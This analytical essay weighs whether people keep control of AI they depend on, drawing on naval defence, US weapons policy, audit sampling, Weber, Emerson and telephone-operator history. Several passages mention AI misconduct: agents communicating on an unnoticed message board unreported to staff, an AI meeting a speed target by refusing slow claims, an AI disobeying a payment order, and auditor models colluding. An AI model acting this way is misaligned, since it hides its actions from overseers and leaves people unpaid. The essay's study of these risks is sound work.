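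Engineers would struggle to build a system from these two conditions alone. *Meaningful human control* (2021) calls them high-level design requirements and notes that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs in order to meet them.

### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues start from the person instead of the machine. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner didn't control the win, because they couldn't win reliably.

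They set four requirements for being in control:

- People must be able to set goals and change them later. A minister who can no longer alter the benefit rules because the AI can't adapt to new ones has lost this ability, even if every payment is correct.
- There must be a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do about it, intervenes, and then senses again.
- The system must have "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.
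- The goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the overall goal and, where their work overlaps, with each other.

The last two requirements often conflict, because a part with more freedom can handle more surprises but also has more ways to depart from the goal. If the claims agency restricts its AI to a few hundred fixed rules, it can easily keep the AI to its policy, but it will lose most of the benefits it bought the AI for.

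Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A delivery company does not control how its drivers steer or stack parcels, but it can use routes and bonuses to control whether the parcels arrive on time. They cite the philosopher Di Nucci, who goes further and thinks people sometimes have to give up control of details to gain control of something larger. By this reasoning, an agency that stops deciding individual claims might get better control of how quickly and fairly it pays people.

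The weak point of this view is the word "reliably". For Chin and colleagues, control of a goal depends on whether an available system has a high chance of achieving it. While the AI works, the claims agency has such a system. If the AI fails and nothing else can decide a million claims, the agency no longer has one, however many goals the minister sets. The definition does not require the fallback to consist of people, so a rules engine would do. But it gives no reason to think that an agency can manage without a fallback.

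### Defending a ship

Navies have controlled some weapons by setting goals in advance for decades, because they had no choice. An anti-ship missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden below the horizon until it is close. If the ship's radar is h₁ metres above the water and the missile is h₂ metres above it, the radar can first detect the missile at a distance of roughly

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres

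A radar 20 metres up can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers this distance in about a minute and a half, and one at 700 metres a second takes 40 seconds. In that time the crew must detect it, identify it and launch an interceptor. If the interceptor misses, the last defence may be an automatic gun with a range of about 1.5 kilometres. The gun has five seconds to destroy the slower missile and about two for the faster one. An officer might have time to approve launching the interceptor, but not firing the gun.

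So officers make the decision beforehand. Senior commanders set the rules of engagement, which state when a ship may use force. Within those rules, the captain decides when the defences may fire automatically and what they may fire at. For example, a captain might let them fire at anything within 10 kilometres that is flying straight towards the ship, below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second, unless it identifies itself as friendly.

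The tracking condition is good for finding faults in such an order. If the approaching object were an airliner at 10,000 metres, the defences would hold their fire, as the captain would want. If it were a friendly jet with a broken transponder, coming in low and fast, they would shoot it down. The captain wants to stop enemy missiles, but the defences respond to height, speed and a missing signal. She could reduce the risk by ordering friendly pilots to stay above 100 metres near the ship. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly recommend giving driverless cars their own lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists.

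They also give their own naval example, in which a British Goalkeeper gun system classified an Argentine Exocet as a friendly missile during the Falklands War because Exocets are made in France. The story can't be right as told, because the Royal Navy did not have Goalkeeper until after that war. Still, a defence that identified missiles by their make would fail in this way.

Having people decide at the time is not obviously safer than having them decide in advance. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Decisions made in advance can also be wrong. A year earlier, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its automatic gun was on standby.

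Ship defence shows that people can keep a real kind of control over work that has a tempo gap. No navy plans to have sailors aim the gun by hand if the automatic system fails, and few people would say the captain has therefore lost control of her ship. But ship defence is an unusually favourable case, because captains can describe the threat in terms a radar can measure and can switch the system off when they reach port. An instruction such as "Pay people who are genuinely too ill to work" is much harder to put in measurable terms.

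*Meaningful human command* (2023) explores how to make such orders more formal through "advance control directives" that people write before they deploy an autonomous system. It focuses on who would be responsible for what the system did, and does not try to settle whether giving orders in advance amounts to control.

### What US policy requires

American policy on autonomous weapons fits this view fairly well. Its main text, the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic testing, and established training and procedures for each system. When the department announced the directive, it emphasised that people who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of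 war and the rules of engagement.

None of this requires a person to approve each shot or to be able to take over the weapon's work. The directive requires senior review for most autonomous weapons, but it exempts operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against sudden attack. It does not apply to cyber operations, where machines can act faster than any missile.

How much judgement is "appropriate" remains open. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes an earlier government paper that calls it "a flexible term". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had copied the clause from the 2012 version instead of making it clearer. Some allies chose similarly flexible wording. British policy, for example, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Flexibility makes sense for a rule that has to cover both a gun with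 two seconds to fire and a drone that circles for hours, but it also lets officials call almost any arrangement appropriate.

The policy is also under revision, so a new text may replace the 2023 wording. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. A Senate committee has approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require designs that leave commanders with ultimate responsibility, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

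The military's plans may stretch the phrase further. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the English version of Bloomberg's report, says that in the doctrine the Pentagon expects a move from systems in which a human starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and people monitor. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true for now, since the doctrine describes the future.

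### Where the comparison with staff breaks down

Besides setting goals for an agency, a minister can replace the people who run it. She hears about their failures from auditors, opposition politicians, rival departments and staff who leak. She can also count on most of the people in charge to want roughly what other citizens want, since they fall ill and pay taxes too. If she had none of these advantages, she might set goals for years without learning that the agency was ignoring them.

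With AI, she keeps part of the first advantage. In some ways, replacing a model is easier than replacing a workforce. An agency could install a different model over a weekend, with no redundancy payments. But the new model may share the old one's mistakes, as many of the AI-written programs did in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Replacement also requires a second supplier with spare capacity.

The minister could use a rival model as an auditor, which would not tire and would have no career to protect. But it would miss any error that both models were prone to make, and the agency would have to prevent the two from cooperating. Insiders who object to wrongdoing are harder to replace. In a department of 30,000 people, somebody usually objects to a scandal, if only because people differ, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all behave alike. Presumably none of the OpenAI agents that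 used the unnoticed message board told the company's staff about it.

Shared interests are the advantage that carries over least. A clerk who is tempted to approve false claims has a salary, a reputation and perhaps a conscience to consider, and might go to prison. An AI has nothing comparable at stake. Its developers can shape its behaviour through training, far more directly than any minister can shape a clerk's, but they have to check that the training worked. Chin and colleagues point out that an organisation chooses the goals of its ordinary tools, but cannot simply change those of a person who works for it. They think some autonomous AI systems may also count as having goals of their own. If so, an agency would have to manage such a system partly as it manages staff, but with fewer of the usual reasons to trust it. (Whether people who cannot do the work would keep the bargaining power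 to have their goals respected is a further worry, and the main one for critics of dependence.)

### Checking work that people cannot follow

With fewer informal sources of warning, the minister needs formal ones. Random checks are a good start, because the number needed does not depend on the size of the operation. If a fraction p of decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is

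(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of the claims agency's decisions are wrong. If staff re-examine 300 a day, they have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. If a thorough check takes an hour and each person has 4.8 productive hours a day, this requires 63 people. The same number would be enough if the agency decided ten million claims a day, but handing the decisions back to people at that scale would require ten times as many staff as before. This is a considerable argument for control by setting goals.

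Rare errors are much harder to find this way. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, a day's sample has only a 3% chance of including one. The agency would need about 100 days to have a 95% chance of finding even one, and by then the AI would have made 10,000 wrong decisions. If those were dangerous prescriptions, this would be far too slow. The agency could check risky claims more often than routine ones, as long as it doesn't rely on the AI to identify the risky ones. It should also choose the sample after the AI has made its decisions, so that the AI cannot treat those claims differently.

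The 63 checkers also have to know how to decide a claim without the AI, or they will only confirm what it did. People who say that control never requires doing the work are therefore right about the minister but not about her whole department, where somebody must still be able to decide claims, even if slowly and in small numbers. Gan and Gan expect a cost-conscious organisation to let these skills fade when its automated checker is good.

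Sometimes even a skilled checker couldn't follow the AI's work. The AI might refuse a claim because of a pattern across 40,000 other claims, more than anyone could read in a month. The agency can then check the facts instead of the reasoning, for example by phoning patients to ask whether they saw the doctor. This only works if the information comes from outside the AI. In Chin and colleagues' terms, a minister who judges the AI by its own reports has a control loop with no independent sensor. Some facts also arrive late, since it may take a year to learn that a refusal left someone sicker.

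The choice of what to measure matters too. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* draws on a distinction by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio between reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send this letter now, and more distant ones, such as the purpose of sending letters at all. A system can follow the close reasons and still fail the distant ones. If the minister asks for 99% of claims to be decided within a day, an AI could do so by refusing every claim that would take longer. This would meet her target but leave sick people unpaid. To notice this, she would have to look at appeals and hardship as well as speed.

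The agency could also test whether the minister's goals make any difference. For one month in one region, it could tell the AI to give claimants the benefit of the doubt when a receipt is missing, and have the checkers count how many such claims it still refuses. If the number stays the same, the minister isn't setting that goal. If it falls, she has learned that the AI follows an ordinary change of policy. She has learned much less about whether it would cooperate with an order to hand its work to another system, and the best way to find that out is to hand over some of the work.

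## The view that dependence which cannot be undone is a loss of control

An AI may obey every order a minister gives it. Some people would still say she has lost control of it if her agency can no longer manage without it, because she no longer has a real choice about whether to use it.

People who hold this view think we can lose control of an AI even while it behaves well. The philosopher Philip Pettit made a similar point about freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). He argued that the slave of a kind master is not free, because the master could stop being kind whenever he liked and the slave could do nothing about it. On this view, a minister whose AI obeys her is in much the same position if she could do nothing if it stopped obeying.

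### Weber on officials nobody can replace

The German sociologist Max Weber raised this worry about government offices before there were computers, in an essay on bureaucracy published soon after his death in 1920 and reprinted in English in *The Anthropology of the State*. Weber thought that people cannot do without a bureaucracy once they have one, because its officials have expert training, specialised roles and long practice. If they stop working, the result is chaos, which replacements drawn from the public can hardly bring under control. He thought the same was true of large private companies.

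Weber also argued that because modern officials serve an office, not a person, their organisation will work for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army only has to replace the people at the top. Bismarck spent years making his ministers depend on him, and was surprised when they carried on calmly after he resigned. A claims AI that nobody can switch off would likewise work for anyone who took it over, and citizens could not get rid of that person by doing without the AI.

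Legal authority doesn't solve the problem either. Weber compares a ruler facing trained officials to an amateur facing an expert. Frederick the Great of Prussia was an absolute monarch, but his officials ignored his angry decrees to abolish serfdom, treating them as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

But Weber did not think that being indispensable is enough to give anyone power. If it were, he wrote, slaves would have held power in every economy that relied on their labour. He also observed that a monarch can easily replace an awkward official, because others are always waiting for promotion. Similarly, the minister can replace one model with another, even if the agency can't do without AI.

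The example of slavery suggests that dependence gives power only to those who can refuse to work and withstand what follows. Slaveholders could punish one person for refusing and keep the labour of the rest. An agency that runs thousands of copies of one model might not be able to do that, since if one copy refused, others probably would too. We can't learn from Weber's essay whether any AI would want to refuse. *Weberian Bureaucracy (2021)*, an encyclopedia entry, describes his model as an ideal type and notes that critics have called it empirically inaccurate, so the model is more useful for raising questions than as evidence.

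### Power as the other side's dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson gave the idea a more exact form. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated one party's power over another as the same thing as the other's dependence:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The more B wants what A provides, and the harder it is to get elsewhere, the more B depends on A. The claims agency became more dependent in both ways, because clinics came to rely on payment within a day and the agency let its other ways of paying them disappear. On this definition, the AI's supplier gained power over the agency without threatening it or even wanting power.

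However, the supplier also depends on the agency. A supplier that gets half its income from the agency will be careful not to upset it. Emerson described four ways an unequal relationship can become more equal. The weaker party can learn to want less, find another source, offer something the stronger party values more, or join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to go. A manual fallback, a rules engine or a second supplier would each be another source.

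Institutions also depend on people, and AI could weaken that dependence too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP, so companies need people as both workers and customers.

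If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and policed the streets, governments would lose many of these reasons to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without any AI seeking power. They think people's influence could shrink, perhaps in an "effectively irreversible" way, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

Suppose a minister orders the claims agency to stop paying people in towns that voted against her. Five thousand clerks could refuse, strike or tell a newspaper, whereas an obedient AI might simply do it. The minister would then have more control than before, and the public would have less. Chin and colleagues note that one group can be in control of a situation that another group has lost control of, so asking whether "people" control an AI can hide who has gained control and who has lost it.

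Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money wouldn't necessarily help. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

The best real-world evidence for this argument comes from rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar income and need little from taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as governments that can be less responsive to their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how far oil is responsible. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so these cases may understate what would happen if AI replaced those people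 too.

Another objection is that people would resist. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI will keep advancing without society hindering it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to be hard to organise, because companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Both sides could be right at different times, since resistance is likely to work better while people can still do without the system they object to.

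### When a threat to withdraw is believable

Suppose the claims AI keeps paying for a treatment that the minister has told it to stop covering, at a cost of A$1 million a day. The company that supplies the AI could fix this but doesn't want to spend the money. The minister threatens to withdraw the system. The company should believe her only if

W < T

Here W is the harm that withdrawal would do to the agency and the public, and T is the harm from tolerating what the system is doing. If W is larger than T, carrying out the threat would hurt the minister's side more than giving in, and the company can work this out as easily as she can. The same reasoning would apply if she were dealing with an AI that had goals of its own and could predict her decisions.

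Tolerating the payments costs A$365 million over a year. If the agency has kept its old rules engine and enough trained staff to handle what the rules can't, switching to them causes A$40 million of disruption, and running them then costs A$400,000 a day more than the AI.

Now suppose the agency has scrapped the rules and let the staff go. It would need a year to rebuild, at a cost of A$300 million, and the outage would cost A$10 million a day in the meantime. (All these figures are invented.)

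| First-year costs | With manual capacity | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | A$40 million | A$3,650 million |
| Running or rebuilding the alternative | A$146 million | A$300 million |
| Total cost of withdrawal (W) | A$186 million | A$3,950 million |
| Cost of tolerating the payments (T) | A$365 million | A$365 million |
| Is the threat believable? | Yes | No |
| Most the agency would tolerate | A$0.5 million a day | A$10.8 million a day |

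The minister has the same legal power to stop the system in both columns. Without manual capacity, though, she would do better to keep the system even if it wasted almost 11% of everything the agency pays out, about 21 times the limit when the agency had that capacity.

A patient minister has slightly more bargaining power, because the agency would only have to rebuild once. If the alternative then cost A$400,000 a day more than the AI, as before, withdrawal would pay for itself after about 17 years, but few ministers plan that far ahead. Parliament could pass a law requiring the agency to switch off any system that disobeyed, but the company might reasonably expect Parliament to repeal it once clinics began to close.

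A partial fallback would help more. If staff could pay the urgent claims by hand, the outage might cost A$3 million a day instead of A$10 million. W would fall to about A$1,400 million, and the most the agency would tolerate would fall to A$3.8 million a day. That is still too high for the threat to be believable over A$1 million a day, but it would protect the agency from much larger losses.

A second supplier could make the threat to withdraw believable without any clerks. If another company could take over within 30 days at the same price, withdrawal would cost A$300 million, less than the A$365 million cost of tolerating the payments. This weakens the case for human reversion in particular, though less so if the second system behaves like the first or the two suppliers agree not to compete for each other's customers.

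The calculation also supports keeping a fallback that nobody uses. A supplier that knows the agency can leave has a reason to fix problems promptly, so the minister may never need to carry out her threat to leave. An auditor who counted only how often the fallback had run would miss this benefit and recommend closing it.

### Fertiliser and the power grid

People already depend just as heavily on technologies that nobody thinks are in charge. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser fed about 48% of the world's population, and farmers have no substitute on that scale. Cities would be in serious trouble within days without electricity. If dependence that people can't undo were itself a loss of control, humanity would have lost control generations ago and mostly been better off for it.

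A government can be legally free to give something up and still be unable to bear the consequences. Sri Lanka banned imports of chemical fertiliser in the spring of 2021. Rice harvests fell sharply, and the government lifted the ban in November. Sri Lanka depended on fertiliser, but it would be odd to say that fertiliser had power over the country.

Defenders of the view reply that fertiliser and electricity have no goals. A power station does not behave worse because its customers have no other supplier. In the terms of the calculation, W is enormous, but T does not rise to match it. An AI with its own goals might exploit a high W, and so might the company that owns it.

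Russia provided about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and cut deliveries sharply in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. European governments had long treated that gas as indispensable, but by 2023 Russia's share had fallen to about 15%. Undoing the dependence proved possible, though expensive.

A counter-reply is that this reply works only against an AI that has goals of its own. If the AI really does what people ask, T is zero and there is nothing to bargain over. The minister no more needs a believable threat against such an AI than she needs one against the power grid. The supplier might still exploit her, but that is an ordinary monopoly problem, which governments have ways of regulating. On this view, people keep control as long as the AI is obedient, however dependent on it they are.

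That would be a good answer if people could be sure of the AI's obedience before they gave up the alternative. In practice the agency loses its clerks first and finds out later whether it needed them. It can treat the fallback as insurance. In the example, losing manual capacity exposes the agency to up to A$3,764 million a year of additional bad behaviour. If keeping that capacity costs A$200 million a year, it is worth the money when the chance of a serious conflict in any year is above

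200 / 3,764 ≈ 5%

This assumes that the other side would push as far as it could, so the true threshold is probably higher. Someone who thinks the chance of conflict is 1% a year has good reason to give up the fallback, while someone who thinks it is 20% should probably keep it.

### Three different claims about dependence

People who worry about dependence often conflate three claims that are supported by quite different evidence: that dependence is a loss of control, that it makes such a loss more likely, and that it makes such a loss harder to repair.

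Whether irreversible dependence counts as a loss of control is mainly a question of definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An obedient AI that nobody can do without meets the second condition but not the first. The report mentions "passive" loss of control, in which over-reliance on AI undermines human control, but its chapter on the subject covers only the "active" kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine control.

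Other definitions lead to much the same answer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI (2026)* defines loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, but they can still do so if the system is obedient. Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, so the minister also stays in control for as long as the AI works. Pettit's idea of freedom supports the claim better, but only where somebody or something could choose to exploit the dependence. It would cover dependence on a company that supplies an AI, and perhaps on an AI with its own goals, but not on the power grid.

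The claim that dependence makes a loss of control *more likely* is empirical. The calculation above describes one way it could happen, and Kulveit and colleagues describe another. A third is that managers have less reason to look for faults if acting on them would do too much harm. But dependence also makes people careful. Governments regulate power grids and airliners strictly because so many lives depend on them, and they might come to treat an indispensable AI similarly. The disputed record of rentier states doesn't settle which effect is stronger, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

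The claim that dependence makes a loss of control *harder to repair* needs much less evidence. People with no substitute for a system can take it out of service only by going without what it provides. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management (2026)* bases its incident response plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The claims agency without manual capacity is a costly case, since it could recover in a year for A$3,950 million.

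Recovery could be impossible if the agency needed the AI to rebuild the alternative. If the AI also wrote the agency's software and hired and trained its staff, switching it off would stop the rebuilding too. The same could be true of a whole economy if other agencies and companies had made the same choice and nobody had clerks or programmers to lend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term "permanent human disempowerment" only for cases in which humanity has lost both its influence over the future and any realistic way to get it back, even if everyone is alive and prosperous.

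Before an agency retires its old rules, it could check how close its dependence on the AI is to becoming irreversible. It could list everything it would need to rebuild the rules, from programmers to the policy manual, and cross out whatever it could get only through the AI. If both the programmers and the manual are crossed out, the agency can't rely on its estimate that rebuilding would take a year.

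## How many people manual operation would take

The six views differ on four factual questions: how many people manual operation would take, whether anyone could find and train them, whether they could act in time, and what happened when earlier operations fell back on people. The headcount comes first because it determines how hard the other three are. An agency could probably hire fifty missing clerks, but it would need a different plan if it were short two million.

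Telephone switching is the best historical case for estimating how many people manual operation would take, because people once did all of it by hand and records of their numbers exist.

### Connecting calls by hand

AT&T provided most American telephone service for much of the twentieth century, and for its first few decades every call on its network went through an operator. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) describe how this worked in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. When somebody wanted to make a call, a light came on at an "A" operator's switchboard, and she asked where the call should go. She could connect some calls herself, but more often she passed them to a "B" operator, who rang the destination and completed the connection. At peak times an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000.

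*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) reports that by the 1920s the telephone industry was connecting more than 65 million calls a day on nearly 15 million telephones. To estimate how many operators this took, the staffing formula multiplies the daily calls by the hours per call and divides by the hours each operator works a day. An A operator handling 250 calls an hour spends 14.4 seconds on each, and a B operator handling 900 spends 4 seconds. If every call needs both, it takes 18.4 seconds of labour, and 65 million calls take about 332,000 hours. At the 4.8 productive hours per person per day assumed for the claims agency, the country would have needed about 69,000 operators.

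The telephone industry employed about 140,000 operators in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930, according to the census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross use. That is two to nearly three times as many as the formula gives. The average operator connected roughly 340 to 460 calls a day, which is under two hours' work at the peak rate.

The formula went wrong because it used the speed of a person working at full speed. Calls bunch at certain hours, and an exchange has to staff for the busy ones. Large exchanges also needed people all night. Some operators handled long-distance calls, which took longer to connect, and others looked up numbers or sorted out calls that had gone wrong. The A operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. A planner who timed a good clerk for an hour and multiplied would make the same mistake. The error would be smaller at the claims agency because a claim,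 unlike a phone call, can wait until a clerk is free.

### Whether every woman would have had to be an operator

The historical record supports a narrower claim than the popular story that, without automation, every woman in America would have ended up working a telephone switchboard. People usually cite the story as proof that some work grows beyond what any possible number of people could do.

Feigenbaum and Gross quote Orbach's 1930 remark that if AT&T kept growing at its then-current rate, "in a few years we will need most of" the young women in American cities. Feigenbaum and Gross go a little further, saying that AT&T would eventually have had to employ essentially all of these women to provide universal service. Neither statement covers older or rural women, and both depend on growth continuing.

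The pool was also small partly because AT&T hired so selectively. It wanted high school graduates of about 18 who had good eyesight, legible handwriting and a pleasing voice and who lived with close relatives, and almost all the women it hired were white and born in America. Feigenbaum and Gross concede that the company was partly responsible for the shortage, though they think it would have faced the same difficulty with a wider pool.

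In 1920, about 4% of the nearly three million young, white, American-born women in work were operators. For the forecast to come true and "most" of them to be operators, that share would have had to grow more than twelvefold. The number of calls grew about sixfold between 1902 and 1937, and at that pace a twelvefold increase takes nearly fifty years, longer than the forecast allowed.

The remark is more plausible if we count everyone hired over time rather than everyone employed at once. AT&T lost up to 40% of its operators a year and had to replace them. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that 13.7% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point between 1910 and 1940. If the operating force had grown sixfold with the same turnover and the same number of young women, about four in five would have worked as operators, though this would have taken decades. That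 is "most" of them, and to a recruiter it might well have felt like all of them.

The other half of the argument concerns the number of possible connections. A network with n subscribers has

n × (n − 1) / 2

possible pairs. A single exchange with 10,000 subscribers has about 50 million, and a service area with 45,000 has just over a billion. Doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the pairs, so it is tempting to conclude that the number of operators must quadruple too.

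But operators connect only the calls people make, and each person calls only some of the other subscribers. The labour in each call grows with the size of a city. Suppose a city has k exchanges of equal size, callers choose whom to ring at random, and only calls to another exchange need a B operator. The share of calls that need one is then 1 − 1/k. The average call takes 14.4 seconds of labour with one exchange and 18.2 with twenty, about a quarter more. The true increase was larger, because some calls would need a third operator to reach the right exchange, and all the operators would have more exchange names to learn and more of the board to reach across. In *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), the telecommunications scholar Milton Mueller confirms that the cost per customer rose as the network grew.

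Employment still did not rise with the square of the number of subscribers. From 1902 to 1937 the number of telephones grew about tenfold, so the number of possible pairs grew about a hundredfold, while employment in the industry grew fivefold. Dial equipment saved some labour towards the end of that period, but it served only 32% of AT&T's telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940. Even if employment would have doubled again without dial equipment, it would have grown only tenfold.

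### A switchboard for the present day

Call volumes from 1990 give a rough idea of how many operators a return to manual operation would have required once automation was well under way. AT&T's long-distance network was carrying more than 115 million calls a day when it failed in January of that year. At 340 to 460 calls a day per operator, the company would have needed 250,000 to 340,000 operators, and probably more, because long-distance calls took longer to connect than local ones. According to Price, the number of operators had already fallen to 40,000 by 1984.

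Suppose Americans today place a billion calls a day, or about three each. That is somewhat fewer than the roughly four a day that the average telephone carried in the 1920s, and it leaves out text messages and data, which no operator could switch. Connecting the calls by hand would take 2.2 to 2.9 million operators, compared with the 1,460 the telecommunications industry had in 2019.

The table also includes a large city just after its exchanges switched to dial. AT&T's engineers expected the change to cut the number of operators in such cities by 70 to 80%.

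| | Operators needed | Operators there | Staffing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large city just after conversion, per 100 earlier operators | 100 | 20 to 30 | 3.3 to 5 |
| AT&T's long-distance calls in 1990 | 250,000 to 340,000 | 40,000 (in 1984) | 6 to 8 |
| A billion calls a day | 2.2 to 2.9 million | 1,460 (in 2019) | 1,500 to 2,000 |

The ratios are rough because the operator counts may not all cover the same group, since some include hotel and office switchboards. Most of the change between the second and third rows comes from the loss of operators, whose number falls by a factor of 27 while calls increase about ninefold.

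The number of operators kept growing after the machines arrived. Price gives 178,000 for 1920 and about 342,000 for the middle of the century, by which time dial served most of the network. AT&T added operators while it automated because demand for calls grew faster than the machines could absorb it. But the size of the payroll in 1950 was a poor measure of the manual fallback, because more and more of those operators were doing what the machines couldn't, such as handling long-distance and information calls.

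Two or three million operators would be between 1 and 2% of the American labour force. AT&T alone employed over 1% of non-farm workers in 1920, and about half of its employees were operators. On these assumptions, a rich country could staff telephone switching, the usual example of work that has grown beyond human scale, if it wanted to badly enough and had years to prepare. The estimate depends most on the assumption that operators in a network of hundreds of millions could keep up the pace of the 1920s, and they probably couldn't. At half that pace, the country would need four to six million operators.

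### Why the operators could not simply go back

Even with enough operators, there would be no switchboards for them to use. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute AT&T's slow automation of switching to its being an "integral task", meaning one that interacts with every other activity in the business. An inventor had built a mechanical switch by 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and finished automating in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, off California. Some of the delay was financial, because mechanical switching brought little profit in small towns. But much of the early delay came from having to change everything that interacted with the operators' work.

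Telephone numbers were the least obvious problem. Callers in big cities used to ask for an exchange by name and then give four digits, but nobody could dial a name on a wheel that had only numbers. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the digits, so that people could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. Operators in the 1920s used those names to find their way around the board. Callers today no longer know them, and a mobile number does not belong to any exchange where an operator could look for it.

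The telephones changed as well. Under the manual system, a customer had only to lift the handset and speak. AT&T had to replace those sets with ones that had dials, then use newspapers, radio announcements and films shown before the main feature to teach the public how to dial. Some customers resented doing the operator's work. Going back would mean giving people a device that can summon an operator, since a mobile phone has no wire to a switchboard.

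The A operator timed each call and wrote the ticket, so when the company replaced her, it had to find another way to monitor and bill for calls. It also had to reorganise emergency calls, directories and help for people who had misdialled. Its costs shifted from wages to equipment, and it could change its prices only with a regulator's approval. A company that went back to operators would have to reverse these changes and ask the regulator to let it charge customers enough to cover two million salaries.

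Feigenbaum and Gross report that preparing an exchange for dial usually took two to three years, while the changeover itself took a few minutes, as workers cut the wires to the old board and connected the new equipment. Workers could presumably have reconnected the old board the next morning, but not after the company had scrapped it, moved into a new building and issued new numbers. The research covers automation, not its reversal, so it does not prove that going back takes as long as going forward. It does suggest that the number of workers needed is only part of what a return to manual operation requires. A claims agency that rebuilds its forms, payment files and contracts with clinics around an AI will face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, however many clerks it can hire.

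### The same sum for AI agents

AI companies have begun to publish figures that appear to fit directly into the formula. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. The agents mostly write code and run experiments. If people took over this work hour for hour, each researcher would have to do 4.1 days' work in a day, including their own.

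Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Agents don't sleep, so over a year that comes to

30,000 × 24 × 365 = 262.8 million hours

Matching that hour for hour would take about 126,000 full-time people at a nominal 2,080 hours a year each, or about 151,000 at the US Army's figure of 1,736 productive hours. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number of agents as "over 30,000", which would make both totals slightly higher.

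An hour of an agent's running time is a poor stand-in for an hour of human work, and can overstate or understate it. Running time alone therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has a worse scale gap than the telephone company.

Agents are often much faster than people, which makes the total too low. METR publishes a well-known measure of AI ability that gives the length of the tasks a model can complete. Anthropic, in a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, explains that this length is the time a person would need and not the time the model runs. METR had found that one model could manage tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas 99.9% of the turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lasted less than about 42 minutes. (Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since real users interrupt and METR's test does not.)

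Agents also run for hours without producing anything a person would have been paid to produce, which makes the total too high. They wait for programs to finish, try things that fail and repeat each other's work. OpenAI's figure is based on running time, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it includes agents started by other agents. If ten of them search the same files for an hour, that counts as ten hours.

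The conversion also treats the agents as working unaided. OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic reported that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session at the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025, so people were still guiding the work.

If each agent-hour replaces five human hours, Anthropic's agents do the work of about 630,000 people. If the agents spend four-fifths of their time on waiting and dead ends and work at human speed the rest of the time, they do the work of about 25,000. Nothing Anthropic has published rules out either number.

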